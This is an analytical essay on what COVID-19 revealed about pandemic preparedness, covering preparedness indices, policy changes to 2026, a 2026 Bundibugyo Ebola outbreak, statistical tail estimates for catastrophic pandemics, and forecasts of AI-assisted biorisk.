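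An epidemic that doubles every three or four days grows about fourfold in a week, so stopping it a week sooner should prevent about three quarters of the deaths. The reduction was only 48%, which implies that infections roughly doubled over the week, as one would expect if advice and fear had already slowed the spread. The inquiry concluded that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It also rejected the criticism that the lockdown was a mistake, because by 23 March the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life. The figure of 23,000 fewer deaths comes from a model and covers only the first wave. Some of the people saved might have died in the second.

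Some countries avoided the dilemma by keeping the virus out. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared 47 islands with 142 other countries and territories. In 2020 and 2021 the islands averaged 59 age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000 people, and the others averaged 193. The researchers, who work in New Zealand, credit geography and border control. Many islands are small and remote with few points of entry, so larger countries can't simply copy them. Being an island also isn't enough, since Britain is an island and didn't keep the virus out.

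China showed that a large country with land borders could also keep the virus out. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that by September 2021 it had had about one infection per 1,000 people, compared with 988 in Afghanistan. But a country has to keep the virus out until its people have some other protection. New Zealand vaccinated most of its population before it reopened in 2022. China abruptly dropped its controls that December, when many of its oldest people had not had enough vaccine doses, and the virus reached most of the country within weeks.

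### Whether prepared countries did better

If countries that prepared for a pandemic fared better, that would be strong evidence that capacity matters and that people can build it. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index can be used to test this, because it was published in October 2019, shortly before the pandemic. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and "risk environment", which includes the quality of government, inequality and public confidence.

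In early results, countries with higher preparedness scores unexpectedly reported more deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger EU countries and Britain, the correlation between score and death rate fell from 0.52 early in the pandemic to about zero by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021. Across a wider set of countries, well-prepared countries' fuller death records and older populations explained much of the paradox. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that at 300 days, a higher score went with slightly more reported deaths. The link disappeared after a correction for missing data, and after a further correction for age, a higher score went with fewer deaths.

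Bollyky and colleagues adjusted infection and fatality rates in 177 countries for age, income, altitude, season and other conditions, and still found no meaningful link with the GHS Index or with WHO's assessments of preparedness. Higher trust, both in government and in other people, was associated with fewer infections. The world might have had 13% fewer infections if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40% fewer if every country had had at least its level of trust between people. These figures assume that trust causes the difference, which the study was not designed to show, and low trust between people tends to go with inequality and corruption. The study left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained.

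A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached the opposite conclusion about preparedness. They divided excess deaths in each of 183 countries by the number expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. This adjustment changed the correlation between the index and excess deaths from 0.11 to −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to do better. The result held when the team allowed for income.

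There are reasons for caution. The result did not hold when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the WHO or The Economist. They attribute this to those models' heavier reliance on reported deaths. They may be right, but a finding that depends on one group's estimates is not very firm. According to the GHS Index website, some of the team also came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

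Among the index's components, government effectiveness had the strongest correlation, at −0.60. Emergency response operations and rehearsals of response plans had correlations of −0.03 and −0.12, neither distinguishable from chance. If the index measured readiness for disease, one would expect these two to have stronger correlations than government effectiveness. It seems to have mainly measured whether a country was well run.

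Later studies mostly fit this reading. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 across 59 countries. The association weakened, and in most years lost significance, when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. However, the sample leaves out most poor countries, and splitting it makes any real effect harder to detect. Boyd and colleagues adjusted for income and corruption and still found that the index predicted lower mortality, though not among islands. For a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000, a score 10 points higher predicted about 27 fewer. Preparedness probably helped somewhat, but general competence, trust and a border that officials could close seem to have mattered more.

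### From unity to division

Before the pandemic, Ord had expected a clear and present danger to unite humanity. He later observed that the pandemic did so at first, but that people divided along existing national and political lines as it dragged on. He concluded that unity lasts a few months, and that governments have to use those months well.

In the United States, vaccines made it possible to measure the harm done by political division. Jacob Wallace and colleagues (2023) matched deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registration records. Once every adult could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43% higher among registered Republicans than among registered Democrats, after adjustment for age and state. There had been no such gap before then. Differences in vaccination are the obvious explanation, though the researchers did not know who had been vaccinated. Because the vaccine was free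 and plentiful, the obstacle was disagreement about whether to take it.

Some people took this kind of disorder as an argument for stricter government. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, tested that idea on mainly advanced countries and found little sign that authoritarian regimes did better than high-trust societies. The comparison includes few authoritarian states and ends in September 2021, before China's policy failed.

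### Which capacities leaned on this virus

Most of what people did well, they did with help from the virus.

| What people did | What made it easier |
|---|---|
| Designed vaccines within weeks | Researchers already knew its relatives, and most patients cleared the infection, which showed that immunity was possible |
| Proved within months that vaccines worked | It was so common that trials gathered enough cases quickly |
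| Made and delivered billions of doses | It spared most people of working age, so factories and transport kept running |
| Stayed at home for long periods | Workers in food, power and health care could accept the risk of going to work |

HIV shows how much the first row matters. People almost never clear it without treatment, and four decades of research have not produced a vaccine. The last two rows depend on low lethality, so they are the weakest evidence about a severe pandemic. The scientific groundwork and the ability of governments and companies to fund and run many projects at once carry over best.

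The virus also had traits that made it hard to contain, so the failure to contain it is weaker evidence of government incompetence than it appears. People could spread it before they felt ill, and many never felt ill enough to stay at home. SARS was far deadlier, killing about a tenth of known patients, yet health workers stopped it in 2003 after about 8,000 cases, largely because patients were most infectious once they were visibly sick.

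Britain's delay is harder to excuse in this way. By the middle of March 2020, hospitals in northern Italy had been overflowing for weeks, and a faster virus would have given ministers less warning.

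## Judging whether governments prepared for the next pandemic

Governments that handled COVID-19 badly could still have learned from it. Stricter rules for laboratories and the wildlife trade would help prevent pandemics, and faster detection and quicker vaccines would improve the response to them. If governments did little about prevention or response after COVID-19, the hopeful reading looks weaker, because it relies on people learning from the shocks they survive.

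Biosecurity experts expected governments to overspend on preparedness at first and then lose interest, a pattern they call the panic-neglect cycle. They planned to spread the early money across many kinds of pandemic and protect it from being diverted once memories of COVID-19 faded. Toby Ord judged in 2024 that even the initial surge in spending had not happened. He thought spending on future pandemics had been disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

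The figures mostly support Ord's view. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a preparedness plan costing about $65 billion over ten years, and in 2022 it asked for $88 billion over five. Congress funded neither. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, sought $3.5 billion from donors in 2022 and raised about $1.5 billion at its main summit. The trillions that governments did spend went to getting through COVID-19. I think the main exception is the European Union, which created a health emergency authority in 2021 with €6 billion for six years.

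### What changed between 2020 and late 2026

In May 2021 the Independent Panel, a review that WHO's members had requested, recommended a pandemic convention within six months and a fund able to raise $5–10 billion a year. The convention took far longer than six months. The World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022, which had raised about $2 billion in total by 2024.

| Area | In early 2020 | Since then |
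|---|---|---|
| International law | Health regulations of 2005 | Amendments in force since 19 September 2025; Pandemic Agreement adopted 20 May 2025 but not open for signature |
| US membership of WHO | Member and largest funder | Left on 22 January 2026 |
| US funding for mRNA vaccines | Research grants, no approved product | Billions of dollars in 2020–21; government began winding down 22 projects on 5 August 2025 |
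| Wastewater monitoring | Scattered, mostly for polio | US national system since September 2020 |
| Genetic surveillance | Few countries sequenced routinely | US sampling of air travellers since September 2021; WHO network of sequencing laboratories since May 2023 |
| N95 masks in the US stockpile | About 1% of the estimated need in a severe pandemic | More than 750 million in January 2022, about a fifth of that need |
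| Indoor air | No US infection standard for ordinary buildings | Voluntary engineering standard since July 2023 |
| Research that makes pathogens more dangerous | US review process of December 2017 | Broader policy in May 2024; presidential order to replace it on 5 May 2025 |

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025 but left its central bargain to an annex. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced during a pandemic, at least half of it free. Both commitments address complaints from the COVID-19 pandemic. After South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries imposed travel bans on it, and poor countries waited longest for vaccines.

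Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, as PAHO explains. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline (WHO, 2026) and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes September's talks as calm but without consensus, even on what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Once the annex is adopted, sixty countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The amendments to the health regulations, which created a formal "pandemic emergency" alert, already bind most countries.

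The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations don't bind the United States, which rejected them in July 2025. The country also stopped funding WHO, withdrew its own staff from the organisation, and then left it. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives WHO's "mishandling of the COVID-19 pandemic" as one reason. The United States was in a sense acting on a lesson from the pandemic, but its withdrawal leaves WHO with less money and one fewer source of information.

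American support for mRNA vaccines fell just as abruptly. In May 2025 the health department canceled a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In August it began winding down 22 more projects worth nearly $500 million. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) reports that the department justified this by saying such vaccines are ineffective against respiratory infections like COVID-19 and influenza. This claim is hard to reconcile even with Ioannidis's low estimate that COVID-19 vaccines, many of which used mRNA, averted 2.5 million deaths.

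Other donors, including Britain, Germany and France, also cut funding for international health and research, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), which finds that funding for treatments fell most steeply. By October 2026, health officials and drug executives were urging governments to fund preparedness as national security (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*), presumably because they think defence budgets are safer from cuts.

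Surveillance is the strongest item in the table. Sewage carries traces of a virus even if nobody gets tested, and in 2024 American researchers found genetic material from H5 bird flu in sewage, some of it probably from milk. But in 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the national sewage monitoring system from about $125 million to $25 million. The buying of protective equipment came closest to a real panic. Britain bought so much, at such high prices, that it wrote off nearly £10 billion of the equipment's value, while many American firms that had started making masks in 2020 closed once cheap imports returned. Cleaner indoor air would help against almost any airborne disease, including one nobody has identified, and requires little effort from the public, but most governments have left it to building owners.

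### The origin dispute and risky research

Nobody has established whether the virus reached people from animals sold in Wuhan or escaped from a laboratory there that studied bat coronaviruses. In June 2025 WHO's expert group said the available evidence suggested animals, but it couldn't rule out a laboratory because China had not supplied the records it asked for. That January, the CIA had judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. Ord thinks credible investigations are about evenly split, and he was surprised that people seemed to care so little that one laboratory might have caused so many deaths.

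Uncertainty about the virus's origin weakened the case for prevention because each theory implies a different remedy. If the virus came from a market, governments should control the trade in live wild animals. If it came from a laboratory, they should restrict experiments that make pathogens deadlier or more contagious, often called gain-of-function research. Supporting either remedy came to look like taking a side in the dispute over the origin, and in the United States the sides were largely partisan. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, by contrast, the source was not in doubt, and governments agreed on two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months.

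The case for laboratory rules depends only modestly on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. If the chance is even, COVID-19 counts as half a case. Adding the influenza of 1977, which probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, gives 1.5 laboratory-caused pandemics in the past century. Proof that COVID-19 came from a market would lower the count to 1, and proof of a leak would raise it to 2. The danger is real either way, and SARS also escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. The same reasoning supports controls on the wildlife trade, through which people probably first caught SARS.

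China banned the eating of wild land animals in February 2020. A US policy issued in May 2024 would have widened the range of experiments that need special review. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to stop federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. A halt is stricter than a review, but this one covers only federally funded research. The officials missed their deadline, which left scientists unsure which experiments the new policy would restrict.

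### Whether anything got faster

A real outbreak tests preparedness better than a list of policies does. In May 2026 laboratories in the Democratic Republic of the Congo identified Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire species that causes most Ebola outbreaks. By 2 December the country had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). That is more than three times as many cases as in its previous worst Ebola outbreak.

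The outbreak also tested the 100 Days Mission, a target the G7 backed in 2021 to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a threat. Lurie and Kelland, in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, compare the response with the one in West Africa in 2014. WHO declared an international emergency 12 days after receiving the first report, compared with 138 days in 2014. The first volunteer received a vaccine 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in 2014.

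Both authors work for CEPI, which was seeking $128 million for these vaccines, so they had reason to stress the speed and the need. The figures are sound, but the timeline starts late. LabMedica's *Diagnostic Gaps Complicate Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Response in Congo* puts the first known death on 24 April, the report to WHO on 5 May and laboratory confirmation on 14 May. Omnicuris (2026), a medical education site, reports that genetic sequencing later dated the start of the spread to February. If so, the virus spread for about three months before anyone identified it. An earlier Ebola outbreak in West Africa also went unidentified from December 2013 to March 2014.

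| Interval | Earlier outbreak | Later outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| First infection to identification of the virus | Ebola, West Africa: about 3 months | Ebola, Congo, 2026: about 3 months, if it began in February |
| Report to WHO to international emergency | Ebola, West Africa: 138 days | Ebola, Congo, 2026: 12 days |
| Identification to first vaccinated volunteer | COVID-19: about 9 weeks | Ebola, Congo, 2026: about 10 weeks |
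| Outbreak declared to trial doses on hand | Ebola (Sudan virus), Uganda, 2022: 79 days | Same virus and country, 2025: 4 days or less |
| Start of outbreak to vaccines in poor countries | COVID-19: 17 months | Mpox: almost 2 years |

The assessment depends a good deal on the baseline. Vaccine development looks transformed since 2014, but some of the improvement stems from West Africa's Ebola epidemic, which led to CEPI's founding in 2017. The time from identifying a virus to vaccinating the first trial volunteer is no shorter than it was in 2020. Still, matching the COVID-19 pace for a disease that threatens few rich countries is an achievement.

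Uganda provides the best evidence for the optimists. When Sudan virus, another Ebola species, broke out there in 2022, experimental vaccines arrived after the last patient had gone home. Researchers left doses and an agreed trial plan in place, and in 2025 they vaccinated the first contacts four days after the government declared a new outbreak. They had no such doses for Bundibugyo. CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* calls the Bundibugyo outbreak a "real-world stress test" of the mission and denies that it was a failure. That seems fair for the laboratories, but less so for the goal of having a vaccine people can use, because regulators had approved none against this species by day 100. Trials in healthy volunteers had begun by then, but it was November before expert groups recommended that vaccines designed for the virus be tested in the outbreak itself, according to WHO's *Two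 new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026).

Mpox is more discouraging because a suitable vaccine, developed against smallpox, already existed. The delay in vaccination therefore came from problems with money, approvals and delivery. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) cites mpox as evidence that access to vaccines is getting worse, and concludes that the world is "not safer from pandemics".

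H5N1 bird flu provides less evidence about preparedness because it has not spread readily between people, so it has tested governments' ability to detect an outbreak but hardly any of their ability to respond. The virus had probably been in American dairy cattle for several months before officials confirmed it in March 2024, and they did not begin a national programme of compulsory milk testing until that December.

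The Ebola response in Congo expanded quickly. In 100 days, it went from one testing laboratory to 19 and from fewer than 10 treatment beds to more than 1,300, according to Global Issues' *100 days of Ebola and the race to stop the spread* (2026). Health workers were following 84% of patients' contacts by 18 August, up from 9% in the first week. But in the eight weeks before 2 December, the rate ranged from 79% to 84%, short of the 95% target. Armed conflict and displacement explain some of the shortfall, so the same teams could probably do better in a peaceful country.

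Late detection is the most harmful of the three failures, because cases multiply while an outbreak goes unnoticed. If an outbreak doubles every three weeks, finding it after six weeks instead of twelve leaves a quarter as many new infections to trace. Fast detection may depend on attention as much as equipment. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* finds that the fastest American detection of and response to an Ebola outbreak came in 2021, when health teams were overstretched but on high alert for unexplained illness.

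### Announcements and working capacity

A checklist drawn up in April 2026 would have credited Congo with a rapid Ebola test and access to an international stockpile of Ebola vaccine, but neither was much use in the outbreak that followed. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 45* explains that the test could not detect Bundibugyo virus, which delayed recognition of the outbreak. Regulators had licensed the vaccine only against Zaire virus, and by August WHO's advisers wanted a trial to find out whether it might also offer some protection against Bundibugyo.

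Dose counts are misleading in the same way. The Serum Institute of India made an Oxford vaccine against Bundibugyo within two weeks, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* lists 620,000 doses in the stockpile. The first trial had 50 volunteers. Stockpiling doses before a trial shows that the vaccine works is a sensible risk because it could save months, but the doses don't count as protection until then.

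Political promises are even easier to count. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness in 2023, which The Independent Panel's *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025) sums up as "important words, not enough material progress". It adopted another on 12 October 2026, by 153 votes to 3, with the United States voting against. Cullinan's *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026) reports that the second declaration acknowledges a funding gap of $15 billion a year, and that an alliance of campaigners found "few concrete, measurable or time-bound commitments" in it. Counting declarations would show steady progress over these three years, while development aid fell to its lowest level since 2009.

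Better measures are times and quantities recorded in real outbreaks or unannounced drills, with times counted from the earliest infection that investigators can later trace. Few such measurements exist. The Independent Panel's *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk, Prevention, Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2026) finds that most monitoring is voluntary or relies on governments' reports about themselves. Two of the outside bodies that check preparedness are also closing, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2026 and the Secretariat in February 2027, though the Secretariat plans to hand its outbreak tracker to a successor.

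## Extrapolating from COVID-19 to far deadlier pandemics

No modern society has lost a tenth of its people to disease, so nobody has direct evidence of how one would cope. Statisticians can still estimate how likely such a pandemic is by placing COVID-19 in a long record of epidemics, fitting a curve to the largest ones and extending it. The curve gives a probability for each death toll, but it doesn't show whether farms and power stations would keep running after that many deaths.

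### Fitting a tail to past epidemics

Most epidemics are small and a few are enormous. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, listed 72 that killed at least 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the mean was 4.9 million, largely because of the Black Death. Analysts often describe the upper end, or tail, of such data with a power law, in which the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people falls as a fixed power of x:

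P(more than x deaths) = C × x^(−α)

C is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly epidemics become rarer as their size increases. An epidemic ten times as large is a tenth as likely if α is 1, and about a quarter as likely if α is 0.62.

Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail exponent (α) of about 0.62 from the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. When α is below 1, the average death toll never stabilizes, because eventually a new epidemic is far deadlier than any earlier one. The exponent stayed below 1 when they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20% and when they dropped up to seven epidemics at a time. COVID-19 had little influence on these results because the pair entered it in April 2020 with 133,500 deaths, below their threshold.

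Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, analyzed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics, and they left COVID-19 out of the fit. They found an exponent of 0.71 for intensity, which they measured as deaths per year as a share of world population. Because this exponent describes deaths per year, it can't simply replace the 0.62 in a calculation about total deaths. They also let the number of new epidemics vary over time. At the 2000 to 2019 rate, they expect an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 about every 59 years and one as intense as the 1918 influenza about every 400 years. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, the interval for an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would fall to 127 years.

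### COVID-19 beside the 1918 influenza

Marani and colleagues estimate that the 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per 1,000 a year and COVID-19 killed 0.33, a seventeenfold difference. But their COVID-19 figure uses deaths reported by spring 2021. WHO's estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths over four years is about 0.7 per 1,000 a year, which makes the 1918 influenza about eight times as intense as COVID-19. With this higher rate, an epidemic like COVID-19 would come roughly once a century on Marani and colleagues' curve relating the intensity of epidemics to their frequency.

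The economist Robert Barro and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the 1918 influenza killed 39 million people, or 2% of humanity, and cut output in a typical country by 6%. COVID-19 killed about one-seventh as large a share of humanity. Nearly half of the dead in 1918 were aged 20 to 40, according to the virologists Jeffery Taubenberger and David Morens. American telephone companies ran so short of operators that they asked customers to make only essential calls. Even so, governments kept functioning and most people stayed fed.

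The 1918 flu is better evidence than COVID-19 that humanity could recover from a far deadlier pandemic, because it had a higher death rate and killed many working-age adults. But in 1918 a much larger share of people grew their own food or lived close to people who did, and far fewer depended on electricity, so the same disease might disrupt a modern economy more. Even a death toll of 2% of the world's population is also only a fifth of the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

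### From 0.28% to 10% of humanity

A tenth of humanity is about 36 times the share that COVID-19 killed. With an α of 0.62, the chance that a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 would kill a tenth of humanity is therefore 36^(−0.62), or about 11%.

Turning this into a yearly probability requires an estimate of how often pandemics as deadly as COVID-19 occur. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) provides one by simulating respiratory epidemics instead of fitting a tail. It estimates that a year with 22 million or more deaths occurs about once every 35 years. Multiplying 1/35 by 11% gives 0.31% a year, or once in about 320 years, which is a 27% chance per century.

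That is alarmingly high but very uncertain. Moving Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of α down or up by one standard error gives 0.47 or 0.91, which changes the 11% to 19% or 4%. Their list of 72 epidemics allows a rough check. Eleven of them killed at least 0.28% of the people then alive, and two of those, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, killed more than a tenth. Two in eleven is 18%, but neither happened in the last six centuries. Three of the other nine struck Mexico in the 16th century, soon after Europeans brought diseases that were new to people there, and no large population is that isolated today.

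The calculation also assumes that the power law continues unchanged far beyond most of the data. It has to fail somewhere, because an epidemic can't kill more people than exist. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, sets out several ways to end the tail. The simplest is a hard cap at the whole population. If x is the share of humanity killed, the chance that a pandemic of at least 0.28% reaches 10% becomes:

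(0.1^(−α) − 1) / (0.0028^(−α) − 1) = (4.17 − 1) / (38.3 − 1) = 8.5%

A hard cap makes little difference because 10% is well below it. A soft cut-off has a much larger effect. It multiplies the probability density by e^(−x/θ), which bends the curve downwards around some size θ.

| Tail, with α = 0.62 | Chance that a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 kills a tenth of humanity | How often that would happen |
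|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 11% | once in 320 years |
| Hard cap at all of humanity | 8.5% | once in 410 years |
| Soft cut-off, θ = 50% of humanity | 5.4% | once in 650 years |
| Soft cut-off, θ = 10% of humanity | 1.5% | once in 2,400 years |
| Soft cut-off, θ = 1% of humanity | 0.00007% | once in 50 million years |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the Black Death, though someone who thinks medicine and sanitation have changed the distribution could still defend it. Corral expects the true cut-off to lie well below the total population, because epidemics tend not to reach everyone in the population they spread through. He doubts anyone can find it from death tolls alone. Most of the curves he compared diverge only above about a billion deaths, and a record of 72 epidemics has roughly a 1% chance of containing an event that large.

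The data may also not follow a power law. The earlier paper *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal curve, which steepens gradually as epidemics get larger. This curve fitted the full list well, and the power law did equally well only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 364,000 deaths. With a lower threshold of 33,000 deaths, the power-law exponent was only 0.34, which would raise the 11% in the worked example to about 30%. That the exponent changes with the threshold suggests a power law may be the wrong model.

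Madhav and colleagues' simulation has a thinner tail. They generated 100,000 versions of the coming year, each with its own outbreaks, travel patterns, vaccines and control measures. A year with 220 million deaths, or 2.8% of humanity, occurred about once in 1,000 years, whereas the plain power law gives one about every 150 years. Doubling the deaths from 110 million to 220 million cuts the simulated frequency fivefold, from once in 200 years to once in 1,000. Extending that slope to a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity gives roughly once in 19,000 years, compared with about once in 1,400 from Marani and colleagues' curve if the deaths are spread over three years.

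These answers differ about sixtyfold, even without the last row of the table. Choosing the curve that fits best isn't enough, because the chance that it is wrong can add more to the overall estimate than the curve itself does. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the cut-off at 1% of humanity and gives the plain power law the remaining 10%. Their combined estimate is about 0.1 × 0.31%, or 0.03% a year. That is once in 3,200 years, compared with once in 50 million for the cut-off curve alone. A very small probability from one fitted curve is therefore believable only if the curve is almost certainly right.

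### What the record leaves out

Chroniclers recorded catastrophes more reliably than smaller outbreaks. Corral found only one epidemic in Cirillo and Taleb's list that began between 735 and 1485, the Black Death. If many smaller medieval epidemics are missing, very large ones make up too big a share of the list and the fitted tail is too heavy. Corral points out that Cirillo and Taleb's test of dropping epidemics at random can't correct for this, because it doesn't restore the missing ones.

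A selection effect works in the opposite direction, because only survivors can observe the evidence. Suppose that 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of losing their people to disease over the past 10,000 years. About 500 would still have people, and their historians would all find a perfect record of survival. Historians on a much safer set of planets would find the same record. The record that Adalja relies on is therefore weak evidence of safety. The problem is much smaller for a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, because plenty of people would survive to record it.

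Extinction rates in other species avoid the problem, since people are here to observe them. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall found that their bound of 1 in 870,000 a year for natural human extinction was consistent with the rate at which other mammals go extinct, and concluded that survivorship bias probably hadn't distorted it much.

Their bound also casts doubt on how Cirillo and Taleb keep deaths below the world population. Corral shows that the way they transform the data piles up the leftover probability just short of everyone dying. With their exponent, about one in 700 epidemics above 200,000 deaths would kill nearly all of humanity. Their list has about one such epidemic a century, so this would happen about once in 70,000 years. If it meant extinction, the rate would be twelve times the bound. This spike in probability comes from the formula, although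 Cirillo and Taleb do call pandemics a potentially existential risk. In a conference abstract from April 2021, Marani and colleagues put the recurrence time of a pandemic that kills most of humanity at under 12,000 years. That estimate also depends on extending a curve far past the data.

Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues offered no such reassurance about dangers that early humans never faced, such as biological warfare. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and killing people is at most a by-product, whereas an attacker could aim for mass death and adapt to people's defences. The frequency of attempts depends on how many people have both the skill and the desire to make them, which can't be estimated from a curve fitted to plagues and influenzas. COVID-19 doesn't help much with that estimate. Even if the virus escaped from a laboratory, the escape would be an accident, and so better evidence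 about laboratory safety than about deliberate attacks.

### What forecasters expected

For engineered pathogens, the main alternative to a fitted curve is expert judgement. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports the results on disease from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the forecasting contest between experts and superforecasters. The median forecasts for events before 2100 were:

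| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills a tenth of humanity within five years | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts' and superforecasters' median estimates differed a hundredfold on the probability that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction, but less than fourfold on the probability that one would kill a tenth of humanity. Dividing each group's first median by its second suggests that the experts thought about one in three such catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in 80. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what would happen after a tenth of humanity had died.

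Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and the organisers had deliberately recruited some people who studied existential risk, so the expert medians may not represent the field. Readers also cannot check the reasoning behind these four forecasts, because the organisers did not ask for written explanations. They feared that the discussion would produce dangerous information.

Forecasters did explain their answers to a less extreme question, whether a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. Most teams began with a historical rate of around 0.3% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. The final medians were far lower, at 3.6% for superforecasters and 8.1% for experts. The most common reason for the lower estimates was better medicine, and one team expected faster vaccine development to contain slow-spreading diseases, much as Adalja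 does. On engineered pathogens, several forecasters thought attack would be easier than defence, while many doubted that states or terrorists would want a weapon they couldn't aim.

In October 2024, Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years, and a 2.2% chance that biological weapons would. They saw COVID-19 as a reason for both a lower estimate, because people had learned something from it, and a higher one, because many people might now refuse distancing and similar measures.

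More recent surveys have focused on whether AI could help people cause an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

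A model that scores well on a written test may not be able to help a beginner in a laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a randomised trial that tested whether AI helped 153 novices with laboratory work over eight weeks. Three core tasks were completed by 6.6% of those with only the internet and 5.2% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025. The median forecaster had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk for 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in a later trial. AI companies have released much more capable models since the trial, so the 0.2% estimate is already out of date.

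The experts in the 2025 survey thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI gave half of non-experts the ability to make a dangerous virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also secured their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

These AI forecasts use a threshold of 100,000 deaths, less than 0.5% of COVID-19's toll, so none of them is about a global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a threshold of a tenth of humanity dying. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI advanced rapidly by 2030, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. The survey doesn't separate pandemics from other causes.

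### If going to work could kill

The people who run farms, power stations and water supplies might refuse to work through a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Extrapolating from COVID-19 with a fitted curve misses this possibility because it treats such a pandemic as a larger COVID-19. To kill a tenth of humanity, a disease would have to kill at least 10% of the people it infected. At a 10% fatality rate, a worker with a 30% chance of catching the disease at work over a year would have a 3% chance of dying as a result. Logging, one of the most dangerous jobs in the United States, kills about 0.1% of its workers a year.

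| Chance of death if infected | Worker's risk of death over the year | Compared with logging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (roughly COVID-19 at age 40, before vaccines) | 0.02% | one fifth |
| 10% | 3% | 30 times |
| 50% | 15% | 150 times |

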